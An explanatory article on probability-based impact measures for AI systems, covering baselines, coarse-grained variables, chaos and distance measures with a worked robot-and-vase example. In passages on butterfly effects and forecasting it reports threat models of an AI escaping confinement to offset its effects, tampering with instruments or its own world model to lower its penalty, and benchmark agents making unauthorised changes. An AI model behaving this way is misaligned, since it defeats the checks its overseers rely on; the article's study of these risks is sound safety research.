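# Measuring an AI system's impact by how much it changes the probabilities of future states

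## What a probability-based impact measure is

An impact measure is a number for how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes the world. AI safety researchers have proposed that designers subtract this number from the system's objective as a penalty, so that the system favors less disruptive plans, or that evaluators use it to score a finished system in a test. A probability-based impact measure compares two probabilistic forecasts of the future. One is for the case where the AI acts, and the other is for a reference case, called the baseline, such as one where the AI was never switched on. The more the forecasts differ, the higher the impact.

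Stuart Armstrong set out the idea in a 2012 post on the web forum LessWrong, *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He suggested that an AI compute two probability distributions over future worlds, one for worlds where its program runs and one for worlds where a chance event has erased the program. The difference between the two distributions would serve as a penalty.

### Why a task objective is not enough

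Designers commonly give an AI system an objective, a formula that assigns a number to each outcome, and the system looks for behaviour that makes the number as large as possible. This causes problems when the formula omits something that matters. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the AI causes that its task did not call for. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so a system that optimises it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at the task.

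Adding a penalty for breaking the vase isn't enough, because the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such possibility in advance. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) extends this point to very powerful systems. An AI told to filter spam from an account could do so by shutting down the internet, and one told to cure a person's cancer could kill her, since that destroys the cancer cells too. A designer who rules out killing people would also have to rule out imprisoning them or taking away their happiness or liberty, and the list must lengthen as the AI's influence over the world grows.

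Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split an ideal objective into a part about the task and a part about how the system should treat its surroundings whatever the task is. Designers get the first part roughly right because they were thinking about the task. The second part has to cover everything that should stay as it is, which links it to the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of describing what an action leaves unchanged.

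*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a set of L attributes. A person wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the robot's objective includes only some. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher. A second theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Optimising a fixed incomplete objective then ends with the person's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The paper's example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community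 well-being. Whichever two are in the objective, total utility rises at first but eventually drops below its starting point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss disappears if the robot holds all the unmentioned attributes constant, because any gain on its objective is then a gain for the person. But the robot would have to hold fixed a large set of things that nobody has listed for it. Impact measures are meant to avoid the need for such a list by limiting how much the robot changes the world as a whole.

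An objective that includes every attribute people care about can still be ruinous, even if its only error is in how it trades one against another. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant's AI that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but whose optimum can still sacrifice satisfaction completely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) counts the bits of information a designer would have to supply, by hand or through training data, to make a fixed objective over outcomes safe for an extremely capable system. Under its conditions, the number is prohibitively large. Both results concern idealised optimisers, and *Fragility of Value* shows only that ruinous objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

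Milder failures of the same kind are common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, run on 11 language models of the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generation. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also made a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to reply to a customer. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests where the model should have asked first, and the rate on unambiguous tasks was 4.1%. For coding agents, *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for runs that complete the job but also cause harm, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Scoring the office benchmark required an explicit set of permitted changes for each task. Specifying these is feasible for a few hundred small tasks with known records,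 but much less so for a robot in a building or an agent with wide access to the internet.

Penalising change in general makes sense only if change is more often bad than good. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average because the current state of the world may already reflect human preferences. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give three reasons why it would: people have improved their surroundings in the past, they still do, and evolution fitted human needs, such as the need for oxygen, to conditions on Earth. The argument is weaker where the status quo is bad or getting worse, so Lindner and colleagues call a penalty on large changes only a coarse approximation to the missing part of the objective.

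### States, policies and two distributions

A state is a description of the world, or of a simulated environment, at one time. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the AI's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The environment supplies transition probabilities: for an action a taken in state s, the probability Pₐ(s, s′) that the next state is s′. Putting the two together gives the chance of moving from s to s′ under the policy:

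P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Pₐ(s, s′)

The sum runs over all the actions the AI might take. Repeating the calculation from a known starting state gives a probability for every state at every later time. The probabilities for each time add up to 1, and together they are called a probability distribution.

The baseline needs its own probability distribution. In their definition of catastrophic performance, Marklund and colleagues add a separate set of transition probabilities for an environment in which nobody deploys an agent, and start both versions from the same state. They then compare how much people would value the two futures, and count the AI as detrimental if its future is worth less than the one without it. An impact measure compares the same two futures without considering their value. Its main attraction is that it requires no account of what people want, but for the same reason it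 cannot distinguish an improvement from a loss.

Armstrong and Levinstein use a notation that works for the real world as well as for a simulation. X is the event that the AI is switched on, and not-X is the event that it isn't. Which one happens depends on a signal that might fail to arrive. P(A|X) is the probability of an outcome A if the AI is on, and P(A|not-X) is its probability if the AI is off. Replacing A with a dot gives the whole distributions, P(·|X) and P(·|not-X). Informally, the AI has low impact if these distributions are not too different.

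One of their examples shows why the measure compares probabilities and not simply what happens in each case. An AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. Partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice and not Bob, and Alice wins by that vote. The AI has changed who governs, but many small things could have decided an election that close, and nobody could have predicted which way the apricots would affect it. Judged in advance, Alice's chance of winning was about the same with the AI as without it, so the breakfast counts as low impact. An AI that tried to get Alice elected, and was likely to succeed, would change that probability a great deal.

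This makes the result depend on who does the forecasting. In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, the AI computes the penalty from its own probability estimates, so an effect it fails to foresee adds nothing to the penalty. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, therefore treats the AI's model of the world as a separate problem, alongside the choice of a baseline and of a way to measure difference.

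### The robot, the box and the vase

Amodei and colleagues' robot can serve as a small example. Suppose that only two facts matter, whether the box reaches the other side of the room and whether the vase is intact at the end of the day, so there are four possible outcomes. The robot can follow a careful plan that goes around the vase or a hasty plan that takes the straight line. The probabilities below are invented.

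| Outcome | Baseline (not-X) | Careful plan (X) | Hasty plan (X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no delivery, vase intact | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| B: box delivered, vase intact | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| C: box delivered, vase broken | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| D: no delivery, vase broken | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the robot off, the box nearly always stays where it is, though somebody else occasionally delivers it. The vase has a 0.01 probability of breaking in an unrelated accident. The careful plan delivers the box with probability 0.97 and leaves the vase broken with probability 0.02. The hasty plan delivers the box with probability 0.98 and leaves the vase broken with probability 0.40. An objective that counts only deliveries therefore favours the hasty plan by 0.01.

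Any useful impact measure should score the careful plan lower. The score will not be zero, however, because in both plans the delivery itself moves most of the probability out of outcome A, and the four numbers don't show that the robot's owner asked for that change.

### The penalised objective

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's full objective as

U = u − μR

Here u is the ordinary objective for the task, R is the impact measure, and μ is the penalty weight, a positive number that sets how much impact counts against success. For the robot, let u be 1 if the box arrives and 0 if it does not, so that its expected value is 0.97 under the careful plan and 0.98 under the hasty one. The careful plan wins if

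0.97 − μR(careful) > 0.98 − μR(hasty)

which is the same as μ × [R(hasty) − R(careful)] > 0.01. The reward for haste is so small that even a modest weight reverses the choice, as long as R separates the two plans at all.

The penalty's weight must be small enough that the agent still does its task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares the vase example with an agent that has to make an omelette. Breaking the eggs is as irreversible as breaking the vase, but the agent cannot make an omelette without doing it. With a suitable weight, the penalty exceeds the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large gain from breaking the eggs.

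Armstrong and Levinstein require u to be bounded, with a maximum that the AI can easily come close to. In Armstrong's 2012 example, an AI earns credit for each paperclip up to a thousand and none after that. A comment under *The mathematics of reduced impact* explains that the bound limits how large a penalty the AI will accept. If u lies between 0 and 1 and the AI can always do nothing without penalty, then doing nothing yields a U of at least 0. The AI will therefore never choose a plan with a penalty greater than 1, which would bring U below 0. Without a bound, enough paperclips could outweigh any amount of disruption.

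They put no bound on R, so that the penalty always grows with impact. But one of the measures they later propose for R, the largest difference between the two probabilities of any single outcome, can never exceed 1. With such an R and a weight below 1, the greatest possible penalty is smaller than the greatest possible reward, so a drastic plan could still gain more reward than it loses to the penalty.

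Turning the formula into a working measure requires four choices. The first is which features to record. The table includes the box and the vase but leaves out the walls, the socket and the position of every atom in the room. The second is a distance that condenses two columns of probabilities into one number. The third is the baseline, whose column would be different if it described a robot that was on but standing still, or a human porter doing the same job. The fourth is the weight μ, which Lindner and colleagues write as λ. They organise the research on impact penalties around the baseline, the measure of deviation and the weight, and treat the choice of features as part of the difficulty with baselines.

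Some impact measures don't compare the probabilities of states. Relative reachability penalises an AI for losing the ability to reach states that it could have reached from the baseline. Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in how well the AI could pursue a set of other goals that someone has to supply. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by replacing the penalty's fixed weight with one that adjusts while the system runs, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur.

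## Choosing which features of the world to compare, and when

The robot's table has only four outcomes because it records only two facts about the room. A complete description would also cover the robot's position, its battery charge and the warmth of its motor. At that level of detail the comparison fails, because every description specifies whether the AI is running, so no world has a positive probability given both X and not-X. If world w contains the running AI, then P(w|not-X) = 0, and if it doesn't, then P(w|X) = 0.

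Suppose that impact is the sum, over all worlds, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. Under X, all the probability lies on worlds with a running AI, so these worlds add 1 to the sum. Under not-X, all of it lies on the remaining worlds, which add another 1. The total is 2 for the careful plan, the hasty plan and a plan that burns down the house, so the penalty has no influence on the choice between them.

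A description that leaves out the AI itself would still include too much. As Armstrong and Levinstein point out, whether the AI is on or off also affects the arrangement of particles around it, and these differences compound over time. Almost none of them matter to anyone, so a usable description has to be coarse enough to leave out the position of each air molecule but detailed enough to show a catastrophe.

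### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is coarse-graining, which means grouping worlds into cells and treating all the worlds in a cell as the same. Designers choose a long list of variables and write V_w for the values that these variables take in world w. Two worlds are equivalent if all their values match:

v ≅ w if and only if V_v = V_w

For a continuous variable such as temperature, the designers divide the scale into ranges. The AI then compares P(V_w|X) with P(V_w|not-X). Both can be above zero because a world with the AI and a world without it can fall in the same range.

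The four rows of the robot's table are cells of this kind, and the result depends on which variables the designer records. If she records only the vase, the probability of breakage is 0.01 in the baseline, 0.02 under the careful plan and 0.40 under the hasty one, so the hasty plan looks much more disruptive. If she records only the box, the probability of delivery is 0.021 in the baseline, 0.97 under the careful plan and 0.98 under the hasty one, so the two plans look almost equally disruptive. A designer who knows that the vase is at risk could have mentioned it in the objective, but the method has to work when she doesn't know what will go wrong.

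Armstrong and Levinstein want to use millions or billions of variables, as varied as possible, and call the approach "twenty billion questions". Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. *The mathematics of reduced impact* also suggests ticket prices for travelling circuses and the amount of pesticide that farmers use on strawberries. Few of these variables matter much in themselves, but Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing at least some of them. The number of cells (possible combinations of values) grows exponentially with the number of variables, so even 300 yes-or-no variables give about 10⁹⁰ cells, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

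The AI only estimates the probabilities of these quantities, so nobody has to measure them all. The definitions can be rough. Designers could define the stock exchange's closing numbers as the signal on a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, but the signal would still sort worlds into cells. In the comments under his 2012 post, Armstrong argued that this makes the task much easier than defining human values. He thought he could define "iron" for a machine within a few weeks, whereas "love" would be far harder, and that even a flawed definition of iron would help if what it picked out changed when an AI misbehaved.

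Designers have to leave out any variable too closely tied to X, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, because it would bring back the zero probabilities. They can include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

Armstrong also wanted a difference in one variable to count as much as a difference in all of them. Two worlds might have the same air pressure, Dow Jones average and volume of sewage in London, but his scheme would treat them as fully distinct if they had different amounts of metal in the upper atmosphere. If the measure averaged over the variables, a million normal readings could hide the one that revealed the AI's activity.

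### Variables the AI can control, and variables nobody cares about

A powerful enough AI could keep every listed variable steady while changing everything else. Armstrong concedes in a 2012 post that it might take over the cosmos and leave economic output and the viewing figures for cat pictures almost unchanged. More plausibly, it would tamper with the instruments that measure them. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that no list can restrain an AI that already controls the world. The list has to restrain it earlier, while it is still gaining power and has to meet all the constraints at once.

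Armstrong's defence was that the AI would gain little from a takeover. It can nearly reach the maximum of its bounded objective by harmless means, so even a small expected penalty should outweigh the benefit. Commenters were less confident, and one quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that a design can be so complicated that it has no obvious deficiencies. The same commenter imagined a group of people building such a set of constraints and a much more intelligent person looking for a loophole. He guessed that each attempt had a 1% chance of success and expected that person, trying every few days, to succeed within a year.

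Variables can also fail by recording changes that are real but unimportant. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that notices it has slightly unbalanced the Earth. Within a billion years the imbalance will shift the orbits of the planets, and measured by displaced mass, the death of every human is trivial by comparison. So restricting the description to large objects such as animals, mountains and planets doesn't make it reflect what people care about.

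Two researchers raised worries in a 2019 LessWrong thread, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on relative reachability, expected a measure that took no account of human values to mostly reflect heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules. Limiting what the AI can perceive would keep air molecules out of the measure, but might also keep out a poisonous gas. Daniel Filan doubted that any measure could work without a description of the world very close to the one people use when they judge outcomes. He suspected that obtaining that description would take as much human input as teaching the AI human values directly, which would make the impact measure unnecessary.

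Naiff and Goel think that learning what counts as impact is still the easier task. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it is a large change. The variables can also stand in for things people value. Few people value the Moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect many things they do value, so recording the Moon is useful. Both points are reasons to expect a rough list of variables to capture much of what matters, but neither helps with the orbits, where a real and very large change affects no one alive.

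### Chaos, and the order of estimating and subtracting

Some differences grow large enough to show up in any reasonable list of variables. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting point grow until they dominate its later state. If an initial forecasting error e doubles in every period τ, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches L, then the forecast lasts for τ × log₂(L/e). Halving the initial error extends it by only one doubling time. For weather, the doubling time is often just a few hours, according to the climate science site RealClimate, so forecasts much beyond two weeks are practically impossible even with a perfect model.

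Not every disturbance grows in this way. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, argue that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because molecular dissipation dominates at such a small scale. But an AI doing useful work disturbs far more than a butterfly does. Filan describes people who wait for a computer program to finish, meet different people as a result and go on to have different children.

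The breakfast on election day is a similar case. Alice's probability of winning is almost the same with or without the AI, but comparing the two histories would show a change of government and all its consequences.

The order of the calculation therefore matters, and Armstrong's 2012 post specifies it: estimate the probability of a cell with the AI, estimate it without the AI, and only then subtract. Suppose that a hurricane is equally likely to strike any of ten stretches of coast. Switching on the AI disturbs the weather and moves the hurricane, but the AI has no idea where to. Each stretch has a probability of 0.1 before and 0.1 after, and every difference is zero. If the AI instead imagined one history with itself and one without, and drew the two independently, the hurricane would land in different places nine times out of ten. The expected difference would be large, although the AI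 had done nothing that anybody could foresee. For any two uncertain quantities a and b,

|E[a] − E[b]| ≤ E[|a − b|]

where E stands for the expected value. Unpredictable differences can cancel on the left-hand side but not on the right.

Naiff and Goel propose that one possible form of the twenty-billion-question measure is the expected value of the largest gap between any feature of the AI's future and the same feature of the baseline future. This takes the gap between individual outcomes before averaging, which is the wrong order. Two fair coins have identical distributions but still land differently half the time, so in a chaotic world this version would penalise an AI that had no predictable effect.

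Lindner and colleagues found the same weakness in the impact penalties that researchers had built. These penalties compared the AI's path through the environment with one specific counterfactual path. In a chaotic environment the two paths diverge whatever the AI does, so a heavy penalty leads it to do nothing. Under a light penalty it acts, but the measure doesn't distinguish harmful side effects from chaotic noise. The problem is worst where the environment is sensitive to actions that almost every task requires, such as moving around. Comparing coarser features helps only partly, because they still reflect changes in the weather.

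They suggest going back to Armstrong and Levinstein's probabilities. Let p(s_t|A) be the probability of state s at time t given the AI's actions A, and p(s_t|B) the probability given the baseline's actions B. Both average over disturbances that don't come from the AI, such as gusts of wind and people's decisions. The penalty is then a divergence between the two distributions. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method for doing this. Averaging also requires a model of how likely each outside disturbance is, which a designer has in a simulator but not in the real world.

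### The dispute over butterfly effects

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers, made the best-known objection to coarse-graining in the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He predicted that the penalty would give the AI a reason to exert enormous power, deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel butterfly effects and force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. In his example, somebody asks a question-answering AI whether a certain computer program ever halts. The AI answers yes, and seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. When the AI realises this, it breaks out of its confinement and destroys Florida, imitating a hurricane as closely as it can.

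Paul Christiano, who had helped Armstrong with the post, was also pessimistic about the proposal but thought that this objection failed. He reasoned that because the task reward is bounded, the AI will not accept a penalty above 1 as long as doing nothing carries no penalty. Designers then need a measure that reliably assigns a penalty of at least 1 to massive nanotechnology while leaving some useful action with a positive score. This works if the AI foresees the consequences before it acts. It is less reassuring if the AI learns about the hurricane only after it has answered, because doing nothing may then carry a penalty, and cancelling the change may reduce the total. Whether the AI has this incentive to cancel the change, known as offsetting, depends on the baseline.

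Christiano also pointed out that the penalty uses the AI's own beliefs. He modelled the hurricane as occurring if an odd number of a million events happen, one of which is the sneeze. If just one of the others is a coin toss that the AI can't predict, the probability of a hurricane is exactly one half with or without the sneeze. Even for a well-informed AI, the sneeze makes little difference when there are many other events. If the AI is 99% sure about each of n other independent events, the sneeze changes the probability of a hurricane by 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.13 for 100 events and less than two billionths for 1,000.

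A commenter called Wedrifid objected that in the actual universe the sneeze does prevent the hurricane, and that the "background probability" only reflects somebody's ignorance. This is true, but the penalty is meant to depend on what the AI knows. Wedrifid's next example was harder to answer. In it, the fact that the program halts proves a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new way of producing energy. The AI can predict that its answer will change the world, and refusing to answer would show the researchers how important the question was. Yudkowsky replied that one such predictable effect was enough for his argument.

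Christiano fell back on a narrower design. The AI is in an insulated box, and the penalty covers only the world outside the box during the next hour. After half an hour, the operators destroy everything in the box except one register that holds the answer, which they read once the hour is over. The penalty therefore doesn't count the effects of the answer, so the AI has no reason to cancel them. Yudkowsky asked whether this was anything more than an AI that cares about one hour, produces a short output and is then blown up. Christiano said the penalty was a formal way of telling the AI to stay in its box, since it removed the incentive to break out and seize its own reward. He granted that the answer could be malicious, and he doubted that anyone could define the box or the hour precisely enough for an AI. He was also sceptical of Armstrong's larger aim of building an AI that could do useful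 work in the world under such a penalty.

Christiano's argument about beliefs deals with the sneeze, because no realistic AI could trace a sneeze to a hurricane, but it doesn't help when the AI can foresee the effects of its actions. Armstrong's own reply was to choose variables that respond unpredictably to small disturbances and more predictably to large ones, requirements he called "a tall order". The Dow Jones average might be a poor choice, because an AI could work out how news of its success would move share prices, but market volatility might be better. An AI that could still foresee the effect would do nothing.

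### Better forecasts bring larger penalties

A penalty that depends on the AI's own forecasts grows as those forecasts improve. Suppose a weak forecaster gives Alice a probability of 0.50 whether or not the AI makes breakfast. A better one, with data on the voter's habits, gives her 0.80 with the apricots and 0.30 without the AI. A nearly perfect one gives her 0.99 and 0.01. The difference rises from 0 to 0.50 to 0.98, although the breakfast is the same each time. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's limitations make their approach easier, because effects it can't predict leave the two probabilities close together. A penalty weight set for a weak system may therefore stop a stronger one from acting.

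Lindner and colleagues reject keeping the AI ignorant as a fix, since an AI has to predict its side effects to avoid them. Krakovna sees a further risk, that the AI might cause butterfly effects on purpose if they are exempt from the penalty. If the AI uses the same model for planning and for the penalty, any effect it can steer is also one it can foresee, so that effect counts toward the penalty. But if designers use a weak model for the penalty and a strong one for planning, the AI could cause effects through chains of events that the weak model treats as noise.

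Chaos limits the problem. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that no intelligence can predict certain things from slightly uncertain starting conditions. Neither a person nor a machine can plan a pinball's path beyond a few bounces. The statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable when single outcomes don't, and a comparison of probabilities relies on those statistics. According to the page, though, the distribution might itself shift chaotically in something as complicated as a brain. Some control is also possible despite chaos. People can partly steer the weather by seeding clouds if they keep adjusting what they do from day to day, and an AI with enough resources could make its own effects predictable in the same way.

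Because the AI calculates its own penalty, it also has a reason to corrupt its forecasts. Naiff and Goel warn that it could alter its model of the world until it believed its impact was low. Even without such tampering, the score can stop matching what people mean by impact if the AI gains a new understanding of physics that changes what the variables refer to. Naiff and Goel found almost no research on either problem for impact measures.

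### The time of comparison

The robot's table describes the vase at the end of the day. A robot that smashed the vase at noon and replaced it with an identical one by evening would score as if nothing had happened. So would a robot that left the vase on the edge of a shelf, if it fell the next morning. An answer in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* gives the example of leaving a vase intact, which seems to have no impact until a man cracks his head on it, and then the impact seems large. If the man would have become a dictator, the assessment changes again. The writer concludes that a true measurement would have to follow the consequences forever.

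Armstrong wanted to penalise the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI would gain nothing by seizing control of the world and putting everything back before an inspection. One commenter objected that the world in a hundred million years will look very different simply because people used the AI for something. The largest deviation would then be huge whatever the AI did, and the penalty would again fail to separate good plans from bad ones. He suggested multiplying each deviation by e^(−t), so that later ones count for less. With t in years, a deviation ten years away would have a weight of about 0.00005, so an AI could cause a disaster then and incur almost no penalty.

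Short windows have the same fault, but worse. Christiano admitted that the AI in his box could send out agents that waited an hour before taking over the world, though he thought it would struggle to do so without some predictable effect in the meantime.

Armstrong and Levinstein consider a much later date in a variant that counts an AI's impact as low if it is undetectable. The AI estimates what an ideal forecaster, given the state of the world perhaps 50 years from now, could conclude about whether the AI had ever been on. A distant date helps with chaotic systems such as the weather, because the forecast for a given day 50 years from now is practically the same whatever the AI does this afternoon. The extinction of a species or the fall of a government could still be detectable. But they concede that an ideal forecaster with complete data might always find some trace of the AI, however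 little it had done. A late date also misses harm that leaves no lasting record, and a date late enough to include every delayed effect would again include the shifted orbits of the planets.

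## Measuring the distance between two distributions of futures

Once the designer has fixed the features and the time of comparison, the penalty has to be a single number that measures how far apart two probability distributions are: p = P(·|X), with the AI on, and q = P(·|not-X), the baseline. Statisticians have many ways to measure this distance. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, review ten of them and show that two distributions can converge under one but not under another. For an impact measure, the choice determines which changes receive the largest penalty.

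### Four distances on the robot's table

For their coarse-grained worlds, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest finding the cell whose probability changes most and taking the size of that change:

R = maxᵢ |p(i) − q(i)|

With the robot off, outcome A (no delivery, vase intact) has a probability of 0.97. It falls to 0.02 under the careful plan and 0.01 under the hasty one, so the largest change in any single outcome's probability is 0.95 for the careful plan and 0.96 for the hasty plan.

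Total variation distance adds up the changes in all the cells and halves the sum, because any probability that leaves one cell has to arrive in another:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |p(i) − q(i)|

The result lies between 0 and 1. It equals the largest difference between any event's probability under p and its probability under q, where an event is any set of cells. Armstrong's 2012 post proposed the same sum without dividing it by 2. The careful plan scores (0.95 + 0.94 + 0.009 + 0.001) / 2 = 0.95, and the hasty plan scores (0.96 + 0.57 + 0.389 + 0.001) / 2 = 0.96.

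Kullback–Leibler divergence uses the ratio of the two probabilities instead of their difference:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the usual order, KL(p‖q) is about 3.66 nats for the careful plan and 4.28 for the hasty plan, and the gap comes from the broken vase. The reverse order, KL(q‖p), gives similar values of 3.68 and 4.36, but almost all of that gap comes from outcome A, where the hasty plan halves an already small probability.

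Chi-squared divergence squares each change and divides it by the baseline probability:

χ²(p‖q) = Σᵢ (p(i) − q(i))² / q(i)

This gives about 45 for the careful plan and 169 for the hasty one. The table below also includes the values for a designer who records only the vase.

| Measure | Careful plan | Hasty plan | Careful, vase only | Hasty, vase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cell difference | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
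| Total variation | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Kullback–Leibler (nats) | 3.66 | 4.28 | 0.004 | 1.18 |
| Chi-squared | 45 | 169 | 0.01 | 15.4 |

On the full table, the largest cell difference and total variation give the two plans nearly the same score, because the delivery itself changes the probabilities so much. Both plans move about 95% of the probability out of outcome A, as the owner wanted, and neither measure depends much on where that probability goes. If the robot breaks the vase while delivering, the same amount of probability moves, but to outcome C instead of B.

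Suppose that a robot doing nothing gets the baseline column, with a 0.021 chance of delivery and no penalty. Under U = u − μR with total variation as R, no weight μ makes the careful plan the best of the three options. It beats the hasty plan only if μ is above 1, and it beats doing nothing only if μ is below 0.949/0.95, or about 0.999. As the designer raises μ, the robot switches directly from the hasty plan to doing nothing. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, the careful plan is best for any μ between about 0.016 and 0.26. With chi-squared, the range is about 0.00008 to 0.021, with an upper limit some 260 times the lower one.

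Chi-squared separates the plans so widely because outcome C, a delivery with a broken vase, is rare in the baseline. The hasty plan raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.39. Squaring that change and dividing by 0.001 gives 151, most of the total of 169. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a guarantee for AI systems based on chi-squared divergence, and compares it with Kullback–Leibler through the ratio p(i)/q(i). Over the outcomes that the AI brings about, Kullback–Leibler averages the logarithm of this ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. For the broken vase, the ratio is 390 and its logarithm is about 6. As an outcome becomes rarer in the baseline, the Kullback–Leibler penalty grows linearly with that logarithm, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially with it.

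The same property makes chi-squared sensitive to mistakes about rare events. If the AI wrongly put the baseline probability of outcome C at 0.0001, that outcome would add about 1,520 to the hasty plan's score instead of about 151. The Kullback–Leibler score would rise by only 0.9, and total variation would hardly change. Chi-squared can also be large when a plan makes a rare but harmless outcome likely. If the table recorded the colour of the tape on the box, and the robot used a roll that nobody else in the building uses, a harmless delivery could score far higher than a broken vase.

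### Outcomes that are impossible in the baseline

Dividing by the baseline probability fails when that probability is zero. Suppose the table also records whether the robot is running. Every outcome with a running robot then has q(i) = 0, and by the convention Gibbs and Su describe, p × ln(p/0) is infinite for any positive p. The careful plan, the hasty plan and every other plan therefore have an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence. Armstrong and Levinstein show that the opposite order, KL(q‖p), is also infinite, because worlds without a running AI have zero probability under X.

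Leaving the robot out of the description solves only part of the problem. The divergence is infinite again if the AI gives even a one-in-a-billion chance to an outcome with zero baseline probability. A designer could assign every cell a tiny baseline probability, but the scores would then depend on the value chosen. With a floor of 10⁻¹², an outcome to which the AI gives a probability of 0.01 adds 0.23 nats to the Kullback–Leibler score and 100 million to chi-squared.

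Armstrong and Levinstein suggest trying bounded Bregman divergences, a family of measures that can stay finite in such cases, but leave open whether they would work. The simplest member of the family is the sum of squared differences, Σᵢ (p(i) − q(i))², which ranks the plans in the robot's table in the wrong order. The careful plan scores 1.79 and the hasty plan 1.40, because squaring gives a lower total when the same change is spread over several cells, and the hasty plan splits its deliveries between intact and broken vases. Hellinger distance, one of the ten measures in Gibbs and Su's review, is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. It never exceeds √2 and ranks the plans correctly, at 1.19 for the careful plan and 1.24 for the hasty one.

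*The mathematics of reduced impact* also considers comparing only the shapes of the two distributions (their averages, their spread, and the number and height of their peaks), ignoring which probability belongs to which world. The hope is that a powerful AI would make the future much more predictable than it would otherwise be. This works surprisingly well on the robot's table. Sorted from largest to smallest, the baseline probabilities are 0.97, 0.02, 0.009 and 0.001, and the careful plan's are 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The total variation between the sorted lists is 0.01 for the careful plan and 0.38 for the hasty one, so delivering the box no longer masks the difference in how the two plans treat the vase. But a robot that put a probability of 0.97 on delivering the box and smashing the vase could match the baseline's shape exactly and score zero. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge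 that, more generally, an AI might remake the world for its own objective and still produce a distribution with the right shape.

The 2012 post has a related proposal based on description length. Someone who knows the forecast for a world with the AI should need very little extra information to describe the forecast for a world without it. Armstrong noticed that the shortest description of the forecast with the AI might be the AI's source code and the fact that it was on, however much damage followed. He suggested requiring all the descriptions to be considerably shorter than that, even if they lost some detail.

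### Merging cells and adding variables

Coarse-graining can never increase total variation. Suppose a designer merges cells 1 and 2. The merged cell's probability changes by

|(p₁ + p₂) − (q₁ + q₂)| ≤ |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂|

so the sum over all cells stays the same or falls. It falls when one cell gains what the other loses. On the robot's table, merging outcomes A and B leaves a cell for an intact vase, merging C and D leaves one for a broken vase, and the careful plan's score drops from 0.95 to 0.01. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which also covers Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergence. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) explains it as the fact that applying the same fixed rule to two random quantities can only make their distributions more alike. In the terms of *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017),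 transforming the data can only make the distributions harder to tell apart.

Adding variables to a description can raise total variation but never lower it. A low score on a coarse description therefore doesn't rule out a high score on a finer one, because probability may have shifted between futures that the coarse description groups together.

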